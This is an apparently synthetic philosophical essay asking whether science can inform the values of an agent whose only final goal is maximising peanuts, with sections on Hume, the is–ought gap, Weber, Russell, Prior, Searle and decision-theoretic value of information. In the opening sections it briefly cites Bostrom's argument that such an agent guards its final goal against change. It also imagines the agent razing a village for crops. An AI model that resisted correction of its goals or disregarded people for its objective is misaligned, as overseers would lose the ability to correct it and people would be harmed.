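# Can empirical science inform values when the final goal is not a human one?

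## The question and the terms it needs

Empirical scientists study what exists, what causes what, and how much of one thing it takes to produce another. Values concern what is worth wanting and what ought to happen. Almost everyone agrees that scientific knowledge helps people get what they already want, but philosophers have long debated whether it can also correct what people want or show that one person's ultimate aims are better than another's.

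Humans are an awkward test case for this question because each person wants many things at once. When somebody quits smoking after reading about lung cancer, it is hard to tell whether a fact overturned a desire or the wish to stay alive outweighed the wish for a cigarette. The peanut agent avoids this complication because it is an imagined agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of peanuts. It does not eat them or enjoy looking at them, and it cares about its own survival, or anybody else's, only so far as that affects the number of peanuts. It can have any level of intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives similar examples of artificial minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or maximising paperclips.

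Suppose the agent hires an agronomist. She can run trials to find out which variety yields most on its soil, how far apart to plant the seeds, and whether spending money on fungicide would save more peanuts than spending it on extra land would produce. An economist could advise the agent to sell half of this year's crop to pay for a larger one next year. A climate scientist could warn it that the region will be too dry in thirty years. None of them has to share the agent's goal. The agronomist may think the goal is absurd and still measure the yields correctly, and the agent can still use her figures. The harder questions are whether peanuts are worth maximising in the first place and whether her data can help answer that.

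### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, also called a terminal or intrinsic goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps achieve something else it wants. The peanut agent wants fertiliser only because it makes the plants grow better, which leads to a bigger crop and so more peanuts. It has no further reason for wanting more peanuts, so that is its final goal.

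The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a human version of the same chain. Helping people in need is good because satisfying their needs is good, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If each thing derives its goodness from the next, the chain has to end at something that "just is" good.

We can tell a subgoal from a final goal by asking whether the agent would still want it if it served no other goal. If a trial shows that fertiliser adds nothing to the crop, the peanut agent stops wanting fertiliser and loses nothing it cared about. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. But it has a reason to protect its final goals, since an agent that stopped wanting peanuts would presumably produce fewer of them.

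Whether a goal is final depends on the agent, not on the thing wanted. For an ordinary farmer, peanuts are instrumental, a way to pay the mortgage. Wanting something for its own sake also doesn't make it good for its own sake. William Frankena's list of things with intrinsic value, which the encyclopedia counts among the most comprehensive suggested, includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. It doesn't include peanuts, which would presumably qualify only through the pleasure of eating them. So the peanut agent can have peanuts as its final goal even if peanuts have no intrinsic value. If we treated final goals and intrinsic value as the same thing, the peanut goal would be right simply because an agent had it, and the dispute would be settled by definition.

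### Two passages from Hume

Much of the argument goes back to two passages in the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. One is in the Book on the passions and the other is in the Book on morals, which came out nearly two years later, according to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. Writers often cite the passages together as if they made one point.

The earlier passage belongs to an attack on the old picture of reason and passion fighting for control of a person. Hume argues that a belief represents something and so can be true or false, whereas a passion (his word for both desires and emotions) represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, is a state that does not refer to any other object. His best-known example, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, is that it is not against reason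 to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He adds that it would be no more unreasonable to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort.

Hume does allow two loose senses in which people can call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, the mistake is in the belief. By this standard, the peanut agent reasons badly if it tends a field that does not exist or waters its plants with brine. If it makes no such mistake, it is not unreasonable, but Hume need not approve of it. He thought that people condemn a wilful murder because of a sentiment they find in themselves when they consider it, and he could feel the same sentiment about an agent that flattened a village to plant peanuts.

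In the later passage, from *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complains that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and is not the case, and then, without warning, every sentence contains an "ought". He says that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the writer should explain how it can follow from statements that are entirely different from it. He adds that this "seems altogether inconceivable", which is strong doubt but not quite a proof. Philosophers now use "is–ought gap" for the firmer claim that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on giving AI systems human values, says that the step from one to the other needs a "normative bridge premise", which further facts cannot supply. For example, "the agent ought to spread gypsum" does not follow from "gypsum raises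 the yield on this soil" without an added premise such as "the agent ought to do whatever raises the yield".

The is–ought passage is about which statements follow from which, and the scratched-finger passage is about whether a desire can be mistaken. A philosopher can accept either passage without the other. Someone who believes people grasp a few basic moral truths directly, by reflection, can agree that no "ought" follows from facts alone and still call the peanut agent irrational for ignoring those truths. Someone else might think that moral conclusions do follow from facts about what makes lives go well, yet grant that an agent with no interest in lives going well has made no error of reasoning.

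The peanut agent can want to maximise peanuts without believing that it *ought* to, because a want is not a statement. It may have no moral opinions at all. The facts in the agronomist's report and this want are enough for it to decide to use gypsum, without any "ought". The is–ought gap is therefore no obstacle to using science to pursue a goal, even an odd one.

### Three meanings of "inform"

"Science informs values" can mean three different things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

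Informing values can mean ranking means, that is, finding the best way to a goal. An agronomist does this when she compares two fertilisers by the number of peanuts each produces. Nobody in the debate denies that scientists can do this. Hume accepted it too, since he thought reason could influence conduct either by discovering causes and effects or by informing us that something we would want exists, and in no other way.

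Informing values can mean revising a goal, when an agent changes or sharpens what it wants because of what it learns. A botanist might ask the peanut agent whether it is counting pods or kernels, and whether a kernel that has started to sprout is still a peanut. The agent may never have settled this. It can learn from her that there is a choice to make, though it is less clear that her knowledge determines which option it should choose. People's goals also change outright. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although they do not yet and may not even like children much. Such a change looks harder for an agent with one fixed aim. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, reports a common view that artificial agents that always maximise a goal never select an action that would change it.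 Bostrom allows exceptions. If others will trade only with agents that honour their promises for their own sake, an agent may benefit from becoming the kind that does.

"Lead" here could mean giving a reason to change a goal or only causing the change, as a knock on the head might. If the peanut agent read a treatise on cashews and a fault in its machinery then made it want cashews, the treatise would have changed its goal but hardly corrected it. Anyone who claims that science can revise goals has to say which meaning they intend.

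Finally, the phrase can mean adjudicating goals, or deciding which final goals are right. Suppose the peanut agent wants a valley for growing peanuts and a charity wants it for housing refugees. Scientists can forecast how many peanuts one plan would yield and how many people the other would shelter. Saying which plan is better requires weighing peanuts against people, and the dispute is over whether any amount of forecasting can settle how to weigh them. Richard Carrier, who is hopeful about a science of morality, separates the two tasks. He says that science certainly answers the question of what an action's consequences will be, and that most informed people accept this but struggle with the idea that it could also answer "What consequences should we value?" He thinks scientists might one day answer that second question, but he does not claim that they have done so by listing consequences.

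The most common mistake is to treat evidence about means as a judgement about goals. Suppose a doctor cites evidence that a patient should stop smoking, and the patient agrees. The patient already wanted to live, and the evidence showed what that required, but it can look as if science has judged a way of life. The opposite mistake is to say that science deals in facts and should keep out of values altogether, which, taken literally, would forbid the peanut agent from reading a soil report to decide how to pursue its goal.

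A subtler mistake is to treat the loss of an instrumental desire as a case of facts correcting a final one. Hume describes wanting a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and says that "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". That longing was instrumental. Hume still wants a pleasant taste and has only learned that this fruit will not provide it. People have so many wants that there is nearly always another one in the background that could explain such a change, and it takes some effort to find. The peanut agent has no other final want. If learning facts made it stop wanting peanuts, no competing desire could explain the change, so it is a sharper test than any smoker of whether facts alone can change a final desire.

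### How much counts as science

The answer can also depend on what "science" means. The word can refer narrowly to laboratory methods, meaning controlled trials, measurement, and statistical tests of hypotheses, or broadly to all reasoning from evidence, including that of historians, detectives, and perhaps philosophers. The neuroscientist Sam Harris, in *Clarifying the Landscape*, dismisses the boundaries between disciplines. He writes that he is interested in what is actual and possible, and that when a neuroscientist settles a debate in the philosophy of mind, it "simply does not matter where these people keep their offices".

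That is a fair point about universities, but it changes what a claim about science and values means. In the narrow sense of "science", the claim that science can adjudicate goals means that some experiment could count against wanting peanuts, and it is hard to describe one. In the broad sense, a sound philosophical argument against wanting peanuts might count as science. The claim is then much easier to defend, but the successes of physics and medicine support it less, because they did not come from arguments of that kind. Many philosophers who did no experiments have believed that reasoning can discover what is worth pursuing.

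Broadening the word "science" does not answer Hume, because his scratched-finger passage is about reason as a whole, including both mathematical demonstration and inference from experience. An opponent has to show that he was wrong about reason.

### Moral realism and the four positions

Sayre-McCord's *Realism, Moral* (2013) defines moral realism as the view that people who make moral judgements claim to report facts, and that some of what they report is true. The version that matters most for the peanut agent adds that these truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Only some accounts of moral realism include this commitment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005).

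Opponents reject one of the two halves of the core definition. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims do not purport to report facts, and may instead express emotions, for example. Error theorists hold that moral claims do purport to report facts, but that none of them is true. If either group is right, there is no moral fact about the peanut goal for a scientist to find.

If realism is right, it is still an open question whether scientists could find moral facts and whether the peanut agent would care about them. Some realists think scientists could find them, because they take moral facts to be natural facts, or at least compatible with natural facts. G. E. Moore thought moral facts were not natural, arguing that whatever natural property a thing has, one can always sensibly ask whether the thing is good. Hume saw that the question of whether the agent would care needs its own argument: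 "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." An agent might learn that maximising peanuts is wrong and continue to do it.

Those who follow Hume hold that science can help an agent pursue any final goal, including the peanut goal, but cannot determine which final goal to have. Harris holds in *The Moral Landscape*, as quoted in The Objective Standard, that questions about values are really about the well-being of conscious creatures, which would let science settle final goals too. Others think that a fully rational agent would see that the peanut goal is not worth having and give it up, with or without experimental evidence. The remaining position is that an agent can reshape its final goal as it learns facts about what the goal involves or leaves unsettled, but that those facts never determine which goal it should have.

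## The view that science can serve any goal but choose none

Hume's followers turned his doubt about deriving an "ought" from facts into a division of labour, in which scientists find out what is the case and what leads to what, and goals come from somewhere else. Four of the best-known defences of this view came in the first half of the twentieth century, from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, the sociologist Max Weber, the physicist Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. All four valued science, and nothing in their arguments prevents it from helping the peanut agent too. They disagreed about where goals come from.

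### Poincaré's point about grammar

In *Dernières pensées* (1917), Poincaré rejected both the hope that scientists would build morality as they had built astronomy and physics and the fear that they would destroy it. Those who held the hope expected that nobody would think of rebelling against the moral law any more than against the law of gravitation. Poincaré called his reason for rejecting both views purely grammatical. If both premises of an argument are in the indicative mood, which states how things are, the conclusion will be in the indicative too. To reach a command such as "do this", at least one premise must be a command. The postulates of geometry and the results of experiments are all in the indicative, so no combination of them will produce a command.

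He imagines a moralist citing scientific evidence that a certain way of living degrades people. The listener can reply that he considers the same effects progress. The evidence may be sound, but the moralist added a verdict to it by using the word "degrade". An ecologist who warned the peanut agent that its plans would ruin a valley would be in the same position. The agent could accept every figure in her report and still regard the result as an improvement.

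One kind of argument does lead to a command. It has the form "do this; you cannot do this without doing that; therefore do that." For the peanut agent, it might be "increase the crop; the crop cannot increase without more calcium; therefore supply calcium." The scientist provides the middle step. Poincaré compares the reasoning to the rods and cranks of a steam engine, which do nothing without steam in the boiler. In people, he thought, the steam is feeling, such as pity or love of country. Something else drives the peanut agent, but the reasoning works the same way.

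He used this to reassure those who feared science. If the reasoning is valid, any feeling in the premises will remain in the conclusion, so good science can only strip away customs that were never essential. Similarly, a discovery might lead the peanut agent to give up ploughing, or even farming if a factory could make real peanuts more cheaply, but the agent would still be trying to produce more peanuts.

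In *La valeur de la science* (1905), Poincaré had said that morality and science can never conflict because they never meet. He qualified this in the later essay, where he thought that doing science could change people's feelings, for example by making them so used to exactness that they came to hate lying. But science would only cause such feelings, since he denied that anyone could prove that we ought to have them.

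His grammatical point is sound, but it applies only to commands. "Supply calcium" is a command, whereas "the agent ought to supply calcium" is in the indicative. Deriving an "ought" from facts does not require deriving a command, so grammar alone cannot show that the attempt will fail.

### What Weber thought scientists could do

Weber gave the fullest account of what scientists can do for someone who already has a goal. In 1904 he was setting out the policy of a journal that wanted to criticise legislation and still be strictly scientific, and he had to explain how it could do both. He wrote in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* that an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do", but it can tell him what he can do and sometimes what he really wants.

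Scientists can find out which means would serve a goal and how likely they are to work. This also lets them criticise the goal indirectly, by showing that pursuing it makes no sense in present conditions. If the peanut agent set out to harvest a million tonnes from one small field, an agronomist could show that the target is unreachable and advise dropping it. But the agent's final goal is to have as many peanuts as possible. Learning that fewer are possible than it expected would lower the number it can aim for, but would not put that goal out of reach.

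They can also work out what else the means will cause, so that a person can see what other things they value would be lost in pursuing an end. A hydrologist might report that irrigating a field will dry up the village wells. Most farmers would see this as a reason to hesitate. The peanut agent would read the same report to find out whether the pickers will move away, or whether the field will run out of water too. If the dry wells don't affect the number of peanuts, the agent loses nothing it values. The only loss it recognises is peanuts it could have had by doing something else.

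Weber's *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture to students in Munich, describes a harder case. Sometimes the only means to an end is one that the person feels bound to reject. A teacher can make a student face the choice between the end and the means, but cannot make that choice for them. The peanut agent never faces this choice, because it cares only about peanuts and so cannot find a means repugnant.

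Finally, scientists can test whether someone's ends are consistent and trace them back to the ultimate standards behind them, which the person may never have put into words. Weber told the students that in taking a stand "you serve this god and you offend the other god". If a government wants cheap food, high farm incomes and low taxes, economists may show that it cannot have all three, but they cannot tell it which to give up. The peanut agent has only one final goal. Its instrumental goals can conflict, since it might want both to plant peanuts in every field each year and to rotate crops to keep disease out of the soil. But both are means to producing peanuts, so scientists can resolve the conflict by forecasting how many each policy would produce. As with pods and kernels, a scientist might still find the goal unsettled, for instance on whether to count the peanuts in existence at one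 time or all those ever grown. Weber would leave that choice to the agent.

Of these services, only finding the means works the same way for the peanut agent as for us. The others sway a person through other things that person values, as the case against smoking does. An agent that values only peanuts will treat them as advice about peanut yields. This is what we would expect if Weber is right.

Weber also made a stronger claim, that ultimate values are in irreconcilable conflict. He asked how anyone could decide scientifically between French and German culture, or refute the command in the Sermon on the Mount to turn the other cheek. It is hard to think of an experiment that would do either, but that doesn't show that nobody could reason their way to an answer. Weber was more cautious in the earlier essay. There he called the validity of such values a matter of faith, but allowed that it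 might be a task for speculative philosophy.

### Where goals come from instead

The limit applies to science's own goals too. Weber points out that doctors take it for granted that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, and that medicine does not address whether life is worth living. Scientists also cannot prove that their results are worth knowing. Einstein made the same point in *Science and Religion*, a 1939 address at Princeton Theological Seminary. He thought someone could know every fact and still be unable to deduce what people should aim for, or even that they should seek the truth. The peanut agent, for example, would value a discovery in astronomy only if it helped the crop.

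Einstein thought that people get their fundamental ends from powerful traditions, which begin in revelation, not proof. He held that people should try to sense the nature of these ends clearly, not to justify them. Two years later, he wrote that religion determines the goal and science provides the means to reach it. This may describe how many people acquire their values, but it gives them no argument to offer someone outside their tradition. Einstein's own highest goal was the free development of individuals in the service of mankind. An engineer could have fixed the peanut goal in the agent as firmly as any tradition fixes Einstein's goal in a child, and on Einstein's account we would have no argument to offer the agent.

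Bertrand Russell accepted this and drew a more radical conclusion in *Science and Ethics*, a chapter of *Religion and Science* (1935). The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure is the ultimate good and tried to work out which criminal code would produce the most of it, concluding that punishments should be much milder. Russell says that all of this belongs to science except the claim that pleasure is the good. If the goal were peanuts instead of pleasure, science could still investigate which criminal code would produce the most, though that code might be less humane.

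Bentham counted everyone's pleasure equally, while Nietzsche thought that only great men mattered for their own sake. Russell could find no evidence that would support either view, and he concluded that questions about ultimate values lie outside knowledge. He thought that "Beauty is good in itself", though phrased as a statement, expresses a wish, roughly "would that everybody loved the beautiful", and a wish is neither true nor false. "I wish that everybody loved the beautiful" can be false, but it is a claim about the speaker's mind and so belongs to psychology. Like Hume, he thought that no desire is irrational in itself. The peanut agent can want peanuts without calling them good in this sense, and it might prefer that nobody else wanted them, since that would probably leave more for it.

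Russell places values outside knowledge chiefly because no one can find an argument to prove that anything has intrinsic value. This does not show that no such argument exists. He also says that mankind cannot know what science cannot discover, but no experiment has established that. In one of his examples, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* helped turn people against slavery by making them imagine themselves as slaves. He treats this as rousing their feelings rather than giving them evidence, but readers who imagine slavery accurately also learn something true about what it is like. They may have gained a reason to oppose it as well as a feeling.

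The division of labour does not depend on Russell's more radical conclusion, since someone who believes that God reveals the right ends can agree that scientists cannot discover them.

### Technical norms

Scientists contribute to the middle step of Poincaré's argument, "you cannot do this without doing that". In *On Norms In General*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) uses the term "technical norm" for a conditional sentence that mentions something wanted in the "if" part and something that must be done in the other, such as "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it". He distinguishes this norm from the factual claim behind it, that the hut will not become habitable unless someone heats it. He calls a claim that one thing is a necessary condition of another an anankastic statement. The claim about the hut is true or false whether or not anybody wants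 to live there.

"If you want more peanuts, you must supply calcium" rests on a claim of this sort, namely that the crop on this soil will not increase unless someone adds calcium. An agronomist can test it by spreading gypsum, which contains calcium, on a random half of the plots in a field and comparing the harvests. If she finds that another change, such as a better variety, raises the yield on the untreated plots, then the claim is false, however much the agent wants peanuts.

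"Must" implies that the means is necessary, but if the gypsum plots do better, the agronomist has shown only that calcium helps. Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, note that the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto allows for weaker technical norms, in which the means is sufficient but not necessary, or only makes the end likely. Much practical advice is probably of this weaker kind.

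Philosophers disagree about whether the technical norm can be true. Von Wright thought it neither described nor prescribed anything, and he admitted that its relation to truth was unclear to him. Niiniluoto holds that it is true exactly when the factual claim behind it is true, though Zwart and colleagues complain that he does not explain why. If he is right, an agronomist might seem able to derive an "ought" from facts alone. She shows that "if you want more peanuts, you must supply calcium" is true, observes that the agent wants more peanuts, and concludes that it must supply calcium.

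The conclusion may mean only that the agent will not reach its goal otherwise, which is another fact, or it may be a real recommendation, which needs more than facts. Suppose an arsonist wants to burn down a barn and can do it only with petrol. He must use petrol in the sense that nothing else will work, but it does not follow that he ought to use it, since he ought to leave the barn alone.

We can show what the recommendation requires by adapting the simple formal version of the hut example that Zwart and colleagues begin with. Let P be "there are more peanuts" and C be "the soil has added calcium". O means "it ought to be the case that", and □ means "it is empirically necessary that".

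1. O(P)
2. □(P → C)
3. □(P → C) → (O(P) → O(C))
4. Therefore, O(C)

The agronomist can establish only line 2. Line 1 is the goal, rewritten as an "ought". Zwart and colleagues get from wanting to obligation by treating a person who wants something as imposing an obligation on herself. Line 3 is the bridging axiom that if something ought to be the case, whatever it requires ought to be the case too. It connects the goal to the fact in line 2. They consider this version too crude because it leaves out actions and change, so they go on to a logic in which actions take the world from one state to another. In that logic, if every path to a bigger crop includes adding calcium, the agent cannot get a bigger crop without adding it. This is a better account of means, but an obligation to act still depends on an obligation to reach the end.

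The simple axiom also proves too much. More peanuts necessarily come with more shells, so the axiom implies that there ought to be more shells, although the agent would be just as happy with peanuts that had none. It treats Weber's unwanted side effects as goals.

The agronomist's facts, then, don't supply the goal or the requirement to take the means to one's goals. That requirement is easy to overlook because most agents meet it. Suppose the peanut agent wants a bigger crop, knows that calcium is necessary, and has a shed full of gypsum but doesn't use it. The agronomist has no more facts about plants to offer. An engineer might find a fault in the agent, or evidence that it doesn't want peanuts after all. But to call it irrational, we need a standard that agents ought to take the means to their goals, which soil tests can't provide.

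A working peanut agent can use science without any such standard, since its desire and the facts are enough to make it act. But that gives us no grounds to criticise an agent that leaves the gypsum in the shed. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot hold by itself.

### Prior's dilemma

The is–ought gap is a claim about logic, and in 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that its simplest version is false. His paper *The Autonomy of Ethics* relies on a harmless rule about "or". If a sentence is true, then so is that sentence with any alternative added to it. So from "peanuts ripen underground" we can derive:

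Peanuts ripen underground or the agent ought to maximise peanuts.

If this mixed sentence is an "ought" statement, we have just derived an "ought" from a fact about plants. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, "peanuts do not ripen underground", and the two entail that the agent ought to maximise peanuts. The second premise is false, but the argument is still valid, and the gap between "is" and "ought" is about what follows from what. Either way, an "ought" statement follows from premises that include none. Prior's own example combined tea-drinking in England with the claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

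Neither argument gives anyone a reason to maximise peanuts. In the one that starts from the fact about plants, we could replace the "ought" clause with "the agent ought to destroy all peanuts" and the argument would still be valid. In the other, our only ground for believing the mixed sentence was that peanuts ripen underground, and we have to deny that to reach the conclusion. Still, if the gap is a law of logic, someone has to state it in a form that the example doesn't refute.

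The philosopher Gillian Russell does this in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), building on earlier work with Greg Restall. In outline, she takes a model, which is a complete description of what is the case and what ought to be in a situation, and considers what happens to a sentence when only the norms change. "Calcium raises the yield" remains true or false as before. But wherever "The agent ought to maximise peanuts" is true, some change in the norms would make it false.

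Suppose a consistent set of purely factual premises entailed that the agent ought to maximise peanuts. Because the premises are consistent, they are true in some model, and the conclusion must be true there too. If we change only the model's norms so that the conclusion becomes false, the premises remain true because they are purely factual. The resulting model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

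The mixed sentence is neither purely factual nor purely normative. It is true whatever the norms are if peanuts ripen underground, and otherwise its truth depends entirely on the norms. This answers both of Prior's arguments. The argument from the fact about plants has a conclusion that is true under any norms as long as its premise is true. One premise of the other argument is that peanuts do not ripen underground. In that case the truth of the mixed sentence, which is also a premise, depends on the norms, so the premises are not purely factual.

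Gillian Russell argues that this barrier is as secure as others that hardly anyone disputes. For example, no number of statements about particular fields entails that calcium helps in every field. Prior's trick works here too, since "calcium helped in this field" entails "calcium helped in this field or it helps in every field". But nobody concludes from this that we can deduce general laws from single cases.

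The comparison also helps the other side. Agronomists accept general claims on the strength of particular trials that don't entail them. An opponent could hope that facts support an "ought" in a similar way, and a result about entailment cannot rule that out. But a general claim about calcium predicts what will happen in the next field, and can be wrong. Anyone who wants to support "peanuts are worth maximising" in this way has to say what it predicts.

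### Searle's promise

John Searle tried to cross the gap without any tricks, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). His example was a man named Jones who promises to pay Smith five dollars. Here it is with the peanut agent in Jones's place:

1. The agent said to a neighbour, "I hereby promise to give you ten sacks of peanuts."
2. The agent promised to give the neighbour ten sacks.
3. The agent placed itself under an obligation to give the neighbour ten sacks.
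4. The agent is under an obligation to give the neighbour ten sacks.
5. The agent ought to give the neighbour ten sacks.

Searle adds that the circumstances must be normal (the speaker is not acting in a play, for instance) and that other things must be equal. He considers the step from promising to obligation true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation.

The standard answer, from R. M. Hare's *The Promising Game* (1964), is that this step relies on accepting the practice of promising. A visiting anthropologist can report that the agent promised, meaning that it used words which people here treat as creating an obligation. She can add that by their rules it ought to deliver the sacks, just as by the rules of chess a player in check must get out of it. She can say both without accepting that anyone really ought to follow the rules. To conclude that the agent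 really ought to deliver the sacks, she needs the further premise that people ought to keep to the practice, which is itself an "ought" claim.

Searle replies that anyone who uses "promise" in its ordinary, committed sense has already accepted that promises create obligations. That may be so, but then line 2, which calls the agent's words a promise, is no longer purely factual and already includes the "ought". If "promise" is used in its detached sense instead, the argument shows only what the agent ought to do under local rules.

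The peanut agent could fully understand promises, use them to get seed on credit, and keep them only when that led to more peanuts. Even if Searle is right that it ought to deliver the sacks, that obligation comes from something the agent chose to say and has no bearing on whether peanuts are worth maximising.

### How much the gap rules out

The view holds up only as a claim about deduction. Consistent, purely factual premises do not entail an "ought" whose truth depends on the norms. This applies equally to every goal, so scientists cannot deduce from facts alone that the agent ought to maximise peanuts or that it ought to stop.

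The claim does not rule out truths about which goals are right, or even the possibility that such truths are natural facts. "The glass contains water" does not logically entail "the glass contains H2O", but chemists discovered that water is H2O. Similarly, goodness might turn out to be a natural property, such as whatever makes conscious lives go well, even though logic alone does not lead from one to the other. Someone who believes this has to say which property it is and what evidence supports the identification. John Dewey objected to the division of labour itself, denying that people can settle their ends separately from the means.

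## How an agent that wants only peanuts would use experiments

Poincaré's middle step was a certainty, "you cannot do this without doing that", which agronomists can rarely offer. A soil report may show that calcium is likely to help, but the peanut agent has to decide whether to spread gypsum before it knows for sure. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, covers this case and gives a way to calculate how much an experiment is worth by an agent's own goal.

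### Expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the peanut agent, the number can be the size of the crop in tonnes. When an act's result is uncertain, the agent judges the act by its expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, planting a field that is equally likely to yield two tonnes or four has an expected utility of three.

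In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent will choose as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. First, it can compare any two options. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Third, if it ranks B between A and C, it values some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B. Fourth, its preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same alternative at the same odds. For example, an agent that prefers the north field to the south field also prefers a coin toss between the north field and a well to a coin toss between the south field and the same well.

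The statistician Leonard Savage extended this in 1954 to agents that start without given probabilities. Torsell (2024) sets out the framework in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. There are states of the world outside the agent's control, outcomes it cares about, and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. If the agent's preferences among acts are coherent, they determine how likely it considers each state and how much it values each outcome. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

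These conditions govern how preferences fit together and place no limit on what the preferences are for. If we assign any numbers we like to a finite list of outcomes and rank gambles by their average number, the ranking will meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It will still meet them if we reverse every preference, so an agent that wants the fewest peanuts can be as consistent as one that wants the most.

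Inconsistency can still leave an agent worse off by its own standard. Suppose the peanut agent preferred Virginia seed to Spanish, Spanish to runner, and runner to Virginia. A trader could offer it each preferred seed in turn, charging a handful of peanuts per swap, until it had its original seed back and fewer peanuts. Bostrom describes a similar trap for beliefs, in which a bookie offers an agent with incoherent probabilities bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. He adds that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookie has little to lose by remaining incoherent. So even the case for consistency depends partly on the agent's circumstances, and it gives the peanut agent no reason to want something other than peanuts.

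### What a soil test is worth

Suppose an agent must plant a field with peanuts and can choose whether to spread gypsum. It estimates from a district survey that there is a 0.4 probability that the soil is poor in calcium. It knows the yields, in tonnes per hectare, from field trials. Too much gypsum does slight harm on good soil.

| | Poor soil (0.4) | Good soil (0.6) | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
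| Gypsum | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.88 |
| No gypsum | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.40 |

The expected yield with gypsum is 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 3.8 = 3.88, so without further information the agent should spread it.

Suppose a laboratory offers a soil test that is right 90% of the time on either kind of soil. The agent can work out in advance how likely each result is. The probability of poor soil and a "poor" result is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability of good soil and a "poor" result is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so a "poor" result has probability 0.42. By Bayes' rule, that result would raise the probability of poor soil from 0.4 to 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.86. A "good" result has probability 0.58 and would lower the probability of poor soil to 0.04 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.07.

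The next table splits each act's expected yield by test result. The top left entry, for instance, is 0.36 × 4.0 + 0.06 × 3.8.

| | Result "poor" | Result "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gypsum | 1.668 | 2.212 | 3.88 |
| No gypsum | 1.140 | 2.260 | 3.40 |

An agent that ignores the test must pick one row and take its total, while an agent that uses it can pick the better entry in each column by spreading gypsum only after a "poor" result. Its expected yield is then 1.668 + 2.260 = 3.928 tonnes per hectare. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own goal, if it learns something before it acts. Here it is 3.928 − 3.88 = 0.048 tonnes per hectare, or 48 kilograms. If one test covers a field of 100 hectares, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 4.8 tonnes of peanuts for it.

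The test is worth something only because a "good" result would change what the agent does. Bostrom points out that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect any of its decisions. A test that was right only 80% of the time would be worth nothing here, because the agent would do best to spread gypsum whatever the result. To be worth anything, the test must be right more than five times in six. A perfect test would be worth 0.12 tonnes per hectare, which is the most that any study of this soil's calcium could be worth to the agent for this decision.

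An agent that wants the fewest peanuts, given the same field and test, starts from the same probability of 0.4 and updates it to the same 0.86 or 0.07, because Bayes' rule does not depend on the agent's goals. Without the test it withholds gypsum and expects 3.40. With the test it picks the smaller entry in each column, withholding gypsum after a "poor" result and spreading it after a "good" one, and expects 1.140 + 2.212 = 3.352. It does the opposite of the peanut agent every time, but it also gains 0.048 from the test, and neither agent would have reason to accuse the laboratory of bias.

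The two gains are equal because there are only two acts. A "good" result makes each agent switch from its original choice, and the switch is worth the same amount in either direction. If the agents could also leave the field bare, the one that wants the fewest peanuts would do so whatever the soil is like, so the test would be worthless to it even though the result is equally accurate for both agents. The peanut agent would still benefit from the test.

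### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent like this. His proof answered a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. A gambler could judge the horse's chance of winning only from the fact that a champion jockey is riding it, or from everything known about the race. The two probabilities may differ, yet each may be correct relative to its evidence. Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer the one based on more evidence.

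Good's answer was that gamblers who act on more evidence can expect to do better at whatever they are trying to do. The proof generalises the second table. For each act *j* and each possible result *k*, let *f(j, k)* be the entry in the table, which is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from cases with that result. An agent that chooses without looking gets the largest row total. One that looks first gets the sum of the largest entries in the columns. And for any table of numbers at all,

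Σₖ maxⱼ *f(j, k)* ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f(j, k)*.

This holds because an agent that has looked can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking. If it does so after every result, it gets the same row total as before. Wherever another act has a higher entry, it can do better by switching to that act. So looking can't lower the agent's expected utility, and will raise it if at least one result that might come up would make the original choice no longer the best.

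The inequality holds for any numbers, so the entries can measure peanuts, paperclips, lives saved or anything else. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for an agent that acts on a history of observations, also by comparing the agent's best choice with an arbitrary fixed action.

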